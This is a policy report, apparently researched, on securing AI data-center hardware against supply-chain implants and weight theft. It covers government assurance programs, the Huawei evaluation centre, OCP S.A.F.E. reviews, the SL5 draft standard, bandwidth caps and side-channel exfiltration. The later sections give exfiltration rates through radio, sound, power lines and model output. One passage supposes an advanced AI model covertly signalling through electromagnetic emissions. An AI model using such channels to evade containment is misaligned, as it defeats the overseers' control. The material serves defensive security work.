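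Suppose three checks would catch 60, 50 and 40 percent of a given kind of Trojan. If they fail independently, the chance that a Trojan gets past all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12 percent. But if all three compare the chip with the same design file, and the Trojan is already in that file, all three miss it. The 12 percent figure therefore depends on an assumption that an attacker would try to break.

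The calculation also needs detection rates, which have to come from experiments in which someone plants known changes. The Bochum team's work is the best public example, but the newest chip it tested was from the 28 nm generation. No comparable public experiment exists for a chip like the H100. In 2024 the National Academies described quantifiable assurance and the Trusted Foundry as two ways of working with commercial suppliers, but found that a comprehensive approach was lacking.

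This is still the better model for AI hardware because it doesn't require anyone to own or clear the factory. It does require the design files and process data, which Nvidia and TSMC have, and an AI developer would have to persuade both companies to let a tester use them.

### Laboratories that examine equipment

The defense authorization act for 2014 required the Pentagon to set up the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC). The center links laboratories across the armed services and defense agencies, including the NSA. A weapons program with a suspicious chip or piece of code can ask these laboratories for help, so it doesn't need its own electron microscopes or specialists.

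JFAC has published advice, mostly through the NSA, but hardly any results. Its 2022 guidance defines three levels of assurance based on how much damage a compromised chip could do. Later documents apply these levels to FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, and advise programs on where to buy them, how to confirm that each is genuine and how to protect the design files. FPGAs are the closest military parallel to AI accelerators, since the Pentagon buys them off the shelf and many come from commercial factories in Asia.

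Programs don't always do the testing available to them. In August 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the Air Force had not identified all the critical components for its missile-warning satellites, had not made its contractor buy custom chips from accredited suppliers, and had not ensured rigorous testing for vulnerabilities. The inspector general concluded that these weak controls gave an adversary an opportunity to tamper with the system, which is not evidence that anyone had done so.

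The Energy Department's Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS) program is closer to what an AI developer needs because it depends on private companies' cooperation. Idaho National Laboratory leads the program, working with several other national laboratories. Specialists take apart equipment used in power grids and other energy systems, list its hardware and software components, and look for vulnerabilities. Manufacturers including Hitachi Energy, Schneider Electric and Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories take part voluntarily. The laboratories report their findings to the manufacturer, which can fix problems before others learn about them.

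This arrangement gives companies a reason to take part, but outsiders learn little. CyTRICS has described its methods and named some of its partners, but it generally doesn't publish results for individual products, so outsiders can't tell how many devices of each model the laboratories opened or how often they found an unexplained part. Neither JFAC nor CyTRICS has publicly reported a hardware implant, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the discovery of an implant planted by a foreign state would very likely be classified.

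### Bans on named suppliers

Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies from signing contracts with companies that use such equipment as a substantial or essential part of their own systems. This applies to an AI developer that sells its models directly to the government, even if the developer uses the equipment only for unrelated work.

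The evidence of compliance is mostly the contractor's own statement. Before signing, the company must make a "reasonable inquiry", which the federal purchasing rules define as a search of information it already has, expressly without the need for an audit. A company that has never asked who made the cameras in a rented data center can therefore honestly give a wrong answer.

In July 2023, the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which runs the government's main purchasing catalogs, found that sellers had listed prohibited equipment in those catalogs. The agency had relied on the sellers' own certifications and on software that searched their price lists, and neither was adequate. The listings were for finished, named products, which are much easier to find than a chip on a circuit board.

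Starting December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of the 2023 National Defense Authorization Act bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers: SMIC, which makes processors and controllers, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. An AI server could contain such chips in its storage drives, power supplies or baseboard management controller. Contractors may rely on certificates from their suppliers without an independent audit. But about half the companies in a 2024 Commerce Department survey didn't know where their older types of chips came from, so many certificates will probably be guesses.

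The ban applies to chips from certain manufacturers, and nobody has to show that a chip is harmful. It covers what agencies buy, so a private developer can ignore it for a cluster it uses itself. The developer could still benefit, because server makers that want government customers will have to ask suppliers about the origin of small parts, and a tester could request the answers.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) set up a council of agencies that can recommend banning suppliers case by case. The heads of the Homeland Security and Defense departments and the director of national intelligence can then issue an order, which contractors look up in a government database. The first public order came only in September 2025, when the intelligence director barred products of Acronis, a Swiss backup and security software company, from certain intelligence contracts.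 No public technical findings accompanied the order. The act also lets an agency head exclude a supplier from the agency's own sensitive purchases, and the Pentagon used that power against an AI developer in 2026.

### The evidence behind the Anthropic designation

In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms prohibiting the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department didn't claim to have found tampering, and no hardware was involved. The case is relevant here because two courts disagreed about how much evidence such a finding needs.

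The older law, Section 3252 of the US military code, is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise subvert it. In August 2026 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under this law. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record as "slim". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the department's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief.

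The memo warned of back doors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during operations, but nothing in the record described how the company could do so. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. The judge pointed out that many defense suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. She also found no sign that the department had considered less drastic measures, as the law requires.

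The other designation, under FASCSA, is still in force. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one on September 25, 2026 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). FASCSA's definition also includes the word "manipulate" and applies to "any person", and the majority held that it requires no bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, the judges wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They considered it enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version and that the department can't keep using old versions forever.

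Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on November 20 that the court would probably grant the request, based on how it had handled three similar cases.

Neither law requires anyone to examine the product. As long as the appeals ruling stands, an agency can exclude a supplier because it controls future versions of its product, as nearly every maker of accelerators or servers does through firmware updates. If the Pentagon designated a server manufacturer, a tester therefore could not infer that someone had found an implant. The reasons might also be secret, since decisions under Section 3252 may draw on non-public information, including intelligence from any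 source, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). FASCSA gives an excluded company 60 days to challenge the agency in court (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026), but that doesn't help a customer who wants to know whether the machines it already owns are safe.

### A shared vocabulary for supply-chain risk

Accreditors, laboratories and purchasing officers need common terms to compare their work, and most US agencies take theirs from Special Publication 800-161, which the standards agency NIST revised in 2022. It explains how to identify the parts whose failure or compromise would do the most harm (criticality analysis) and how to record where a part came from and who has handled it (provenance). It also recommends that buyers write security requirements into contracts and have suppliers pass them on to their own suppliers. The SL5 draft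 follows this guidance directly for hardware.

The document doesn't set a threshold for passing. One of its controls, SR-10, calls for an organization to inspect systems or components for tampering, but the organization decides which ones to inspect and whether to do so at random, on a schedule or when something looks suspicious. A developer could report that it has implemented SR-10 whether it opens one server a year or a thousand. A tester should therefore ask how many machines the staff opened, how they chose them and what they compared them with.

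GAO has used practices drawn from NIST's guidance to assess federal agencies. In December 2020 it reported that none of 23 civilian agencies had fully implemented all seven basic practices, and that 14 had implemented none. In 2023 it found that the Defense Department had fully implemented four of the seven and partially implemented the other three. GAO checked whether agencies had strategies and procedures but didn't open any equipment, so an agency that had implemented all seven practices could still have had an implant in its servers.

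### What AI developers could borrow

| Program | Evidence it relies on | Who checks it | Use to a private AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted suppliers | Clearances, factory controls, custody records | Defense Microelectronics Activity | Only through government work |
| Quantifiable assurance | Measurements of designs and chips | Pentagon engineers and contractors | The method, if vendors share their files |
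| JFAC | Laboratory examination | Defense laboratories | Published guidance only |
| CyTRICS | Laboratory examination | National laboratories | A model for an AI program |
| Sections 889 and 5949 | Suppliers' statements | Mostly the contractors | Public lists to compare with parts records |
| FASCSA orders | Any information, including secret intelligence | Agency heads | A warning, usually without the reasons |

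Laboratory access is the easiest part to copy. The national laboratories can already do paid work for private companies when it doesn't interfere with their government work, so a developer could send them servers without a new law. The laboratories also have their own reason to learn how to inspect this equipment, because in October 2025 the Energy Department announced a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the same kind of accelerators that AI developers buy. Following the CyTRICS model, Nvidia and the server makers could give the laboratories design files and golden samples in confidence, in return for hearing first about any problem.

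Developers could also pool their samples. If one developer has a laboratory examine 60 randomly chosen boards with a reliable method and all are clean, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of boards from that production run carry an implant. If five developers each submit 60 boards from the same run and all 300 are clean, the limit falls to about 1 percent. Pooling helps detect only tampering at the factory, so each developer would still have to sample its own deliveries for signs of interdiction.

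A government laboratory has an advantage over a commercial one because its staff may hold clearances and know what implants the intelligence agencies have found. But if it found a device that its own government had planted, the developer might never hear about it. The NSA belongs to JFAC and also runs the interdictions described in its own newsletter, and US authorities have put trackers in AI servers. The contract could reduce the risk of an unreported device by having a commercial laboratory examine some of the same machines, chosen by the developer.

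Accreditation would be much harder to copy, because the Pentagon could offer contracts and security clearances that a private developer can't. Parts of it might work at the end of the supply chain, such as in a Texas plant that assembles servers for one large customer. That customer could pay for background checks on the people who handle its boards and restrict who enters the assembly line. This would protect the last steps before shipping, but not the chip's fabrication and packaging in Taiwan.

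## What independent reviewers with access have been able to establish

American government laboratories publish almost nothing about the equipment they examine. Britain has published much more about one supplier, Huawei, in seven annual reports on a laboratory whose staff could read the company's source code. The staff found hundreds of flaws a year, but eight years after they first tried to match that code to the finished software, they had succeeded in only eight cases.

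### A decade inside Huawei's equipment

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the center, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say over which products the center examined. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort for about six months while they waited for it. From 2014, an Oversight Board reported on the center every year, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

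In 2018 the center's 38 staff evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone and internet companies, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. That is about one product per employee per year, on top of other work. An AI cluster that used 20 different products with their own firmware, each needing a fresh evaluation twice a year, would fully occupy a similar team.

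Reading the source code is useful only if the equipment runs software built from it. The center therefore tried to compile Huawei's code and compare the result with the files Huawei shipped. It didn't require a reproducible build, but it had to be able to explain any differences.

| Year | Progress in matching source code to shipped software |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt fails because Huawei has sent only part of the code |
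| 2016 | Huawei promises the full code and build tools |
| 2018 | One product matches, but no British operator can install that version |
| 2019 | Eight product builds match |
| 2020 | Huawei again supplies eight matching builds and promises the same for every product it sells to British operators from December |

Most of the trouble came from how Huawei built its software. The center found files left over from earlier builds on the build machines, compilers that could produce different output from the same source, and components with the same version number but different contents. These are signs of carelessness, but they would also make a malicious change easy to hide. Even the eight matches came from a special project for Britain rather than Huawei's normal process, so the NCSC doubted that they would last (HCSEC Oversight Board, *Annual Report 2020*).

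### What "limited assurance" meant

In 2016 the board advised the government that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated" (HCSEC Oversight Board, *2016 Annual Report*). Two years later it could provide "only limited assurance" of this (HCSEC Oversight Board, *2017 Annual Report*), and it repeated that judgment in 2019 and 2020. The reviewers had learned more about how Huawei worked, so the change doesn't necessarily mean the equipment had become worse. The NCSC attributed a rise in reported flaws in 2019 partly to the center's growing skill. An AI developer that commissions a serious review should likewise expect its confidence to fall at first.

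The board could offer even limited assurance only because the center's work had made the defects fairly well understood. The NCSC thought new problems were highly likely in products the center hadn't examined. Huawei supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, and the center had to analyze each version separately. Hyperscalers also order custom servers, so a review of one company's machines may not apply to another's.

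The NCSC said it did not believe the defects were the result of interference by the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) said the board's findings confirmed that back doors in its technology "do not exist", but the board had not concluded that. The NCSC was explaining the flaws the center had found, at a time when nobody could show that most of the equipment ran the code the center had read. A state also has less need for a back door in a product with hundreds of ordinary flaws, since it can exploit one without leaving evidence of intent.

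Almost all the published findings concern software. When US sanctions forced Huawei to replace American components in 2019, the board expected the center to need much more effort to analyze hardware. The NCSC changed its advice in July 2020 after further sanctions, concluding that Huawei might have to design chips with entirely new tools and that gaining confidence in the resulting equipment would be "extremely challenging" and perhaps impossible (NCSC). AI accelerators change less abruptly, but each generation brings a new chip and new firmware, so part of what reviewers have learned no longer applies.

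The center also relied on Huawei to send it equipment. In 2020 the hardware for six of its nine requests arrived late, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products (HCSEC Oversight Board, *Annual Report 2021*). The board was satisfied that the late deliveries did no harm. But a laboratory that examines units sent by the manufacturer can't find an implant that someone added to a different unit on its way to a customer.

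The British government has since ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*). The 2021 report appears to be the last one published. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve the next one. The government later ended the oversight committee, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The reviewers had government backing and could criticize Huawei openly, but they couldn't make ministers keep publishing their reports.

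### Reviews that a vendor commissions

No AI developer has an arrangement like the one in Banbury. The nearest industry equivalent is the S.A.F.E. program of the Open Compute Project (OCP), a group through which data-center companies share hardware designs. The program aims to let many customers rely on one outside review of a device's firmware.

*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), written by staff of the security consultancy NCC Group, describes the process from the reviewers' side. The vendor chooses an approved reviewer, agrees on what to examine, and hands over technical documents, circuit schematics and source code. The reviewer starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack the device, how, and what they would want from it. The reviewer then looks for flaws, sends the vendor a confidential report, and tests the vendor's fixes. If the vendor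 asks, the reviewer also writes a short public report with the hash of the exact firmware version and a severity score for each vulnerability listed.

| Scope | What the reviewer examines | An example from NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source code, start-up checks, embedded passwords and keys | Mistakes in how firmware combines cryptographic functions |
| 2 | The boundaries between parts of a device | An unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected area, which let one attack the other |
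| 3 | Resistance to physical attack | Deliberate electrical or other faults that might make a processor skip its firmware check |

The scopes build on one another, and a vendor can choose different ones for different parts of a chip. No scope includes opening delivered machines to look for added components. Scope 3 comes closest, but it tests whether a device would resist a physical attack, which a reviewer can do with a single sample. The reviewer may, however, receive the schematics and the planned position of every component, which River Loop's engineers did not have when they took apart Supermicro boards. With the vendor's permission, the reviewer could compare a customer's boards with those files at little extra cost.

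An operator can also use the public report to check whether a reviewer has examined the firmware version whose hash appears in a server's attestation. Intel planned to demonstrate this in October 2023, according to Russinovich and Kelly. A match is strong evidence only if the reviewer knows that the source code it read produces that firmware, a problem the British center worked on for years. The program's main document, the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), doesn't require reviewers to rebuild the firmware. However, IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), a brochure from another approved reviewer, lists the build environment among the things the company examines.

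An OCP S.A.F.E. review doesn't pass or fail a product. Kondziela and colleagues write that it assures buyers only that someone examined the firmware using a common approach. Companies' marketing is less careful. For example, the firmware maker AMI calls itself "OCP S.A.F.E Approved", and IOActive offers to help clients achieve "certification". Buyers should ignore both labels and read the short report to see which scope the reviewer covered and which flaws remain.

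The vendor controls what becomes public. It can keep a serious finding out of the report until it has a fix, normally for up to 90 days, which is reasonable because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. It can also withhold the whole report, so a product without a public report may never have been reviewed, or the review may have gone badly.

Some rules protect the reviewer's independence. A company can't review a vendor that controls it, and OCP excludes firms affiliated with sellers of exploits. OCP can also suspend a reviewer, for example for endorsing firmware with a built-in password. A reviewer that hasn't received enough information can refuse to write the short report. But the vendor still chooses the reviewer and normally pays for the work, so a firm that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. IOActive also helped write the requirements for reviewers, which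 is evidence of its expertise but gives it a stake in the program's reputation.

### The Caliptra and AMI reviews

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust that several chipmakers are building into their products, had an unusually public review. In 2023 NCC Group examined an early version for Microsoft and reported 26 vulnerabilities. The number is less alarming because the reviewers found the flaws while the developers could still change the design. Flaws in circuitry or permanent start-up code are very hard to repair once the chip is made.

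NCC Group reviewed the shared Caliptra design. Its review would not cover a mistake a company made when connecting Caliptra to the rest of an accelerator chip, or a change made at the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned chip against its design code among the research problems that still need solving.

AMI's reviews show how easily buyers can misread an endorsement. In late 2024, AMI completed S.A.F.E. reviews of two open-source products, start-up firmware for servers with AMD's Genoa processors and a BMC system called MegaRAC Community Edition. It published short reports on both, with the BMC report dated December 10, 2024. Three months later, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, the flaw that let attackers bypass the login on AMI's BMC software.

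The review almost certainly didn't cover the affected code, so the reviewers didn't necessarily miss anything. The public entry for the flaw lists SPx, AMI's older commercial BMC line, while the reviewers examined the Community Edition, a separate product based on OpenBMC. A buyer who knew only that AMI's MegaRAC had been through a S.A.F.E. review could have thought the review covered SPx, which ran on many of the servers in use.

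Researchers reported critical flaws in OpenBMC in 2026, and nobody has said publicly whether the version of the Community Edition reviewed in 2024 contained them. Server makers adapt AMI's code before they ship it, so even a perfect review of AMI's product would not have caught the makers who left AMI's test key in their firmware.

This matters for AI clusters because NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers rely on BMCs, and NVIDIA warns that BMCs often depend on other companies' firmware. A tester should ask for the hash of the BMC firmware on the developer's machines and look for it in the published reports. If it isn't there, the vendor's endorsement doesn't cover that firmware.

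### Few reports on accelerators

Reviews of storage drives and server firmware are easier to find than reviews of AI chips. In October 2023 Russinovich and Kelly announced that SK hynix had published a short report on one of its drives. They said AMD was one of the first companies to "prototype publishing" a report on its MI300X accelerators, but it isn't clear that a finished report followed. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a S.A.F.E. report for any accelerator, although it is one of Caliptra's founders.

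The H100 has also passed outside testing under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Its validation was announced in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia with the process. The standard covers, for example, whether a device uses approved encryption and protects its keys. Validation is useful evidence about those functions, but the tests don't search the rest of the firmware for back doors.

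Even a published report on the MI300X might have left out the parts around it. In February 2025 AMD disclosed three flaws in the accelerator's management controller that could let an attacker interrupt its operation or corrupt data, according to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025). One was rated high severity. Nobody outside AMD can tell whether a reviewer ever looked at that controller.

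Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found that chip makers rarely invite leading security researchers to stress-test their products. There are exceptions, such as the audits by staff and third parties that AMD (2026) credits with finding a group of vulnerabilities in its EPYC server processors, including one in a debugging interface that a privileged attacker could switch on. Chip makers have commercial reasons for caution, since a review exposes designs that competitors want to see and may uncover embarrassing flaws. But most of what the public knows about weaknesses in server hardware comes from researchers who worked without the vendor's design files, and their successes suggest that experts with those files would find more.

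### Who could review an AI developer today

Commercial firms such as NCC Group and IOActive have the most relevant skills. They can read firmware, attack devices in a laboratory and keep a client's secrets. IOActive estimates that a first S.A.F.E. review takes between a few weeks and a couple of months (IOActive, *OCP Certified Assessor*), so a developer could commission several before its next cluster arrives. But the developer doesn't own the source code or the schematics, so the firm will have to work from public files unless Nvidia and the server maker agree to take part.

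Some reviewers, such as the research firm SemiAnalysis, test AI clouds by renting machines like any other customer. In *Most neoclouds suck at security*, SemiAnalysis reports serious and recurring failures among the newer cloud companies that specialize in AI. These findings carry more weight because the providers had good reason to perform well for a firm that rates them. A tenant can check how well customers are separated from one another, or whether the software is up to date, but can't physically inspect the hardware.

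Evaluation startups and nonprofits already work with AI developers, but most of them study how models behave, which takes different skills from testing hardware. A few also work on security. For example, the startup Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, wrote a 2025 paper with Anthropic on protecting models with confidential computing. Such a group could sensibly lead a review and hire a hardware laboratory to do the hardware testing. The national laboratories have the equipment and clearances, but they usually report in confidence.

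Outside auditors will soon have access at several of these companies. The White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also set up internal safety teams. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors have to check.

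Nothing published so far includes hardware in the scope of the audits. An audit of internal controls would normally show whether a company follows its procedure for accepting new servers, not whether the procedure could detect an implant. A company could still ask for a broader audit. The January standards could also require auditors to report how many servers staff opened and what staff compared them with, which would cost little.

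The list of companies is at least as important as the standards. It omits the contract manufacturers, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, which run many of the machines that Anthropic and OpenAI train on. It includes Nvidia, whose auditor could examine things that no customer's auditor can, such as who may use the firmware signing keys and how Nvidia protects its build servers. If Nvidia let that auditor share even a short statement on those two points, every developer that buys its accelerators would benefit.

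| Reviewer | Access | Skill with hardware | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Huawei center | Full source code, equipment sent by Huawei | Strong on firmware, less tested on chips | Owned by Huawei, under government oversight | Annual reports until 2021, then none |
| S.A.F.E. reviewers | Source code and schematics from the vendor | Strong | Vendor chooses them | Short report, if the vendor agrees |
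| Outside researchers, such as Binarly | Public firmware, devices they buy | Strong | High, though many sell security products | High, usually after a delay for repairs |
| Cloud testers, such as SemiAnalysis | An ordinary customer's | Can't inspect hardware | Fairly high, with a business to promote | High |
| Evaluation groups | Models and some internal documents | Usually little | Rely on the developer for access | Depends on the agreement |
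| National laboratories | Equipment and files from willing manufacturers | Very strong | No sales interest, but part of a government that also plants devices | Low |
| Auditors under the December commitment | Company records and staff, probably | Unknown | The audited company hires them | Unknown |

The reviewers in the first two rows had the best access but the least control over what the public could read. Outside researchers have less access but more control over what they publish. A developer could combine the two approaches by letting a S.A.F.E. reviewer work with the vendor's files while a second firm, hired by the developer rather than the vendor, examines machines from the developer's own deliveries. The two would have to share their findings, and the vendor would have to agree to that in advance.

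## Tests that assume the hardware is already compromised

None of these reviewers can show that a delivered server is free of implants. A developer can instead assume that some of its servers contain one, and build the cluster so that an attacker gains little from it. The tester then checks the barriers around the servers. This requires much less help from vendors. For example, a limit of 10 kilobits per second on the only link out of a building holds whether or not someone altered a server board in Taiwan.

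### What the SL5 draft demands

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, is the most detailed public plan of this kind. It adds requirements to NIST's general catalog of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but that doesn't commit either company to following it.

The draft is fairly thin on the supply chain. Six of its nine supply-chain controls mainly require the organization to follow SP 800-161, the NIST guidance that sets no threshold for passing. Developers must also test sample accelerators and inspect critical components, but Thiergart and colleagues don't say how large the sample should be. The Bochum experiments also showed how much even careful inspection can miss.

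The draft's heavier demands concern isolation. The network where a developer trains and uses its most sensitive models must have no connection to any outside network. Inside it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", separate groups of machines that run only tested and signed software. Each enclave must fit in one facility. Hardware at its boundary limits how much data can leave per second, and this limit should hold even if every other defense has failed unnoticed. Staff carry larger transfers by hand on encrypted drives. Where the wider isolated network links two sites, the traffic passes through two encryptors in series from different suppliers, a rule the draft takes from the NSA.

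The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. Staff remove or disable all wireless equipment, and shielded racks around the weights must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

These measures would have stopped the beacon the NSA planted in Syria, because it needed the victim's network to contact its operators. They would also make a similar device easier to notice, since any attempt to reach an outside address would stand out on a network with no outside connections. The draft calls for shielded racks because states can extract information from the electromagnetic signals computers give off, and an advanced AI model might use those signals to communicate secretly. The shielding would also hinder an implant with its own radio, such as the NSA's IRONCHEF tool.

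The draft lets each developer decide the size of the cap and how often to test it. It also lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager certify the company's own facilities, and lists as an open question whether this "provides meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation. A tester should treat such a certificate as a statement by the company and give more weight to the measurements behind it, because someone else can repeat them.

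### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A cap on outbound bandwidth slows large transfers. At 1 megabit per second, one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 93 days to leave.

| Outgoing rate | 1 terabyte of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Under a millisecond |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | Under a millisecond |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 0.03 seconds |
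| 10 bits per second | 25,000 years | 26 seconds |

A model is probably still worth stealing if the theft takes 93 days, but not if it takes 25 years. The thief could first shrink the weights by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. This would make the file four times smaller, with some loss of quality, and cut the theft to 23 days at the higher rate and about six years at the lower one.

An encryption key is so small that no practical cap on outbound data would stop it from leaving. This matters if the attacker already has a copy of the encrypted weights, perhaps from a backup. The draft's hand-carried drives create more of these copies, and a thief who secretly copied one would need an implant inside the enclave to send out only the key. A tester should ask where every encrypted copy is, whether each drive has its own key, and whether staff destroy that key after loading the weights.

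The cap also does little to protect other small secrets. A megabyte of training code can be exfiltrated in about 13 minutes at 10 kilobits per second.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that must leave the enclave. A public chatbot doesn't meet that condition. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that one large group of racks serving customers needs several gigabits per second. At 2 gigabits per second, a terabyte could leave in just over an hour. The cap suits a model that a developer uses internally, such as for AI research, which is the draft's main use case.

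Even then the output needs trimming. An enclave that sends out 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, at about four characters each, transmits 320 kilobits per second. An implant that replaced all of that text with stolen data could send out a terabyte in about 290 days, but users would notice at once. If the implant hid its data in 1 percent of the traffic, the theft would take almost 80 years. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, which lowers the output cap the enclave needs.

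### A design from RAND and guidance from NIST

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a narrower design that covers only data centers that run finished models. Its SL5 facilities are divided into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. RAND also recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design does what its specification says, for the most sensitive parts. Designers would leave out every feature the facility doesn't need, which also leaves less to prove.

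RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them impractical for most other uses. Training is an especially poor fit because researchers constantly change their code. RAND thinks developers could build such facilities now with proven technology. That is more optimistic than its 2024 judgment that SL5 was not yet possible, though building these facilities is a much easier task. The proofs cover the design, but a tester would still have to check that the delivered hardware matches it.

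NIST's final guidance is aimed at weaker attackers. In Special Publication 800-234, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapt 60 security controls to supercomputers, including those that train AI models. They start from NIST's "moderate" baseline, meant for systems whose compromise would cause serious harm, rather than its "high" baseline, meant for systems where the harm would be severe or catastrophic. The guidance is a sensible starting point for a university or a national laboratory, but a developer could follow all of it without being ready for the attackers SL5 is meant to withstand.

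A July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), applies this work to AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson name hardware back doors installed by states as a threat, but leave the supply chain to a separate NIST effort. They mention that some high-security data centers can limit the rate of traffic in and out, but don't propose a limit. They also write that AI data centers still lack established security standards. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a workshop that month lists talks on three separate efforts: the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from NIST's own AI center. Testers do not yet have one agreed standard to measure a cluster against.

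### Drills, planted transmitters and measurements

The draft requires regular tests in which someone tries to exfiltrate data. In the most useful version, the testers have full control of a server inside the enclave, as if an implant had already succeeded. They fill a dummy file with random numbers and spend 24 hours trying to send it out by any route they can find, while a separate instrument outside the enclave measures how much arrives. If the cap is 10 kilobits per second, no more than 108 megabytes should get through. If more does, the limiter is faulty or the testers have found a way around it.

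This test has a clear pass mark and doesn't depend on who built the servers. It covers only the routes the testers thought of, so they also need to look for routes outside the network.

To test the radio shielding, the testers can place a transmitter of known strength inside the shielded enclosure and measure how much of its signal gets out. MIRI suggests nearly the same check with a jammer. The testers should repeat the measurement with the racks running and every cable and pipe connected, because openings weaken a shield. They should also switch on a few hidden transmitters without telling the security staff, to find out whether anyone is listening for signals that shouldn't be there.

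MIRI's survey lists the other physical paths out of a data center, with speeds researchers have reached in experiments. The last column below shows how long a terabyte of weights would take to transfer at each speed.

| Path | Experiment | Rate | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Ordinary memory chips, through a 15 cm concrete wall | 100 kilobits/s | 2.5 years |
| Sound in air | Purpose-built ultrasonic devices, 6 m apart | 180 kilobits/s | 1.4 years |
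| Vibration in metal | Devices attached to both sides of a 6 cm steel block | 17 megabits/s | 5 days |
| Power cable | Software that varies the processor's power use | 1 kilobit/s | 250 years |
| Magnetic field | Varying processor load, 1.5 m away, through a metal cage | 40 bits/s | 6,300 years |

The radio, power-cable and magnetic experiments needed no added transmitter, so a hacker who controlled the software could use those paths without a hardware implant. The steel experiment used carefully prepared surfaces, which an attacker is unlikely to find between server racks. An implant designed for power cables could send megabits per second, as household power-line adapters do. Coolant can also carry sound and electrical signals, and someone could hide an optical fiber in almost any solid object.

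Some remedies are simple. An air gap between racks stops most vibration, and letting the coolant fall through open air in a tank breaks the path through the water. MIRI's full set of barriers, filters and sensors would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks, or at most about 0.5 percent of the racks' price. This estimate leaves out the guards and inspections the design depends on.

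These estimates come from three weeks of research, and nobody has built or attacked a prototype. MIRI was also considering a different problem, where international inspectors monitor a data center whose owner might cheat. An owner caught once would lose, so a good chance of detection might deter cheating. But a foreign state with an implant in an AI developer's server only needs to get the weights out once, and being caught afterward may do it little harm. The developer has one advantage over the inspectors, because the guards and building staff work for it.

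### Why radio and power lines are hard to bound

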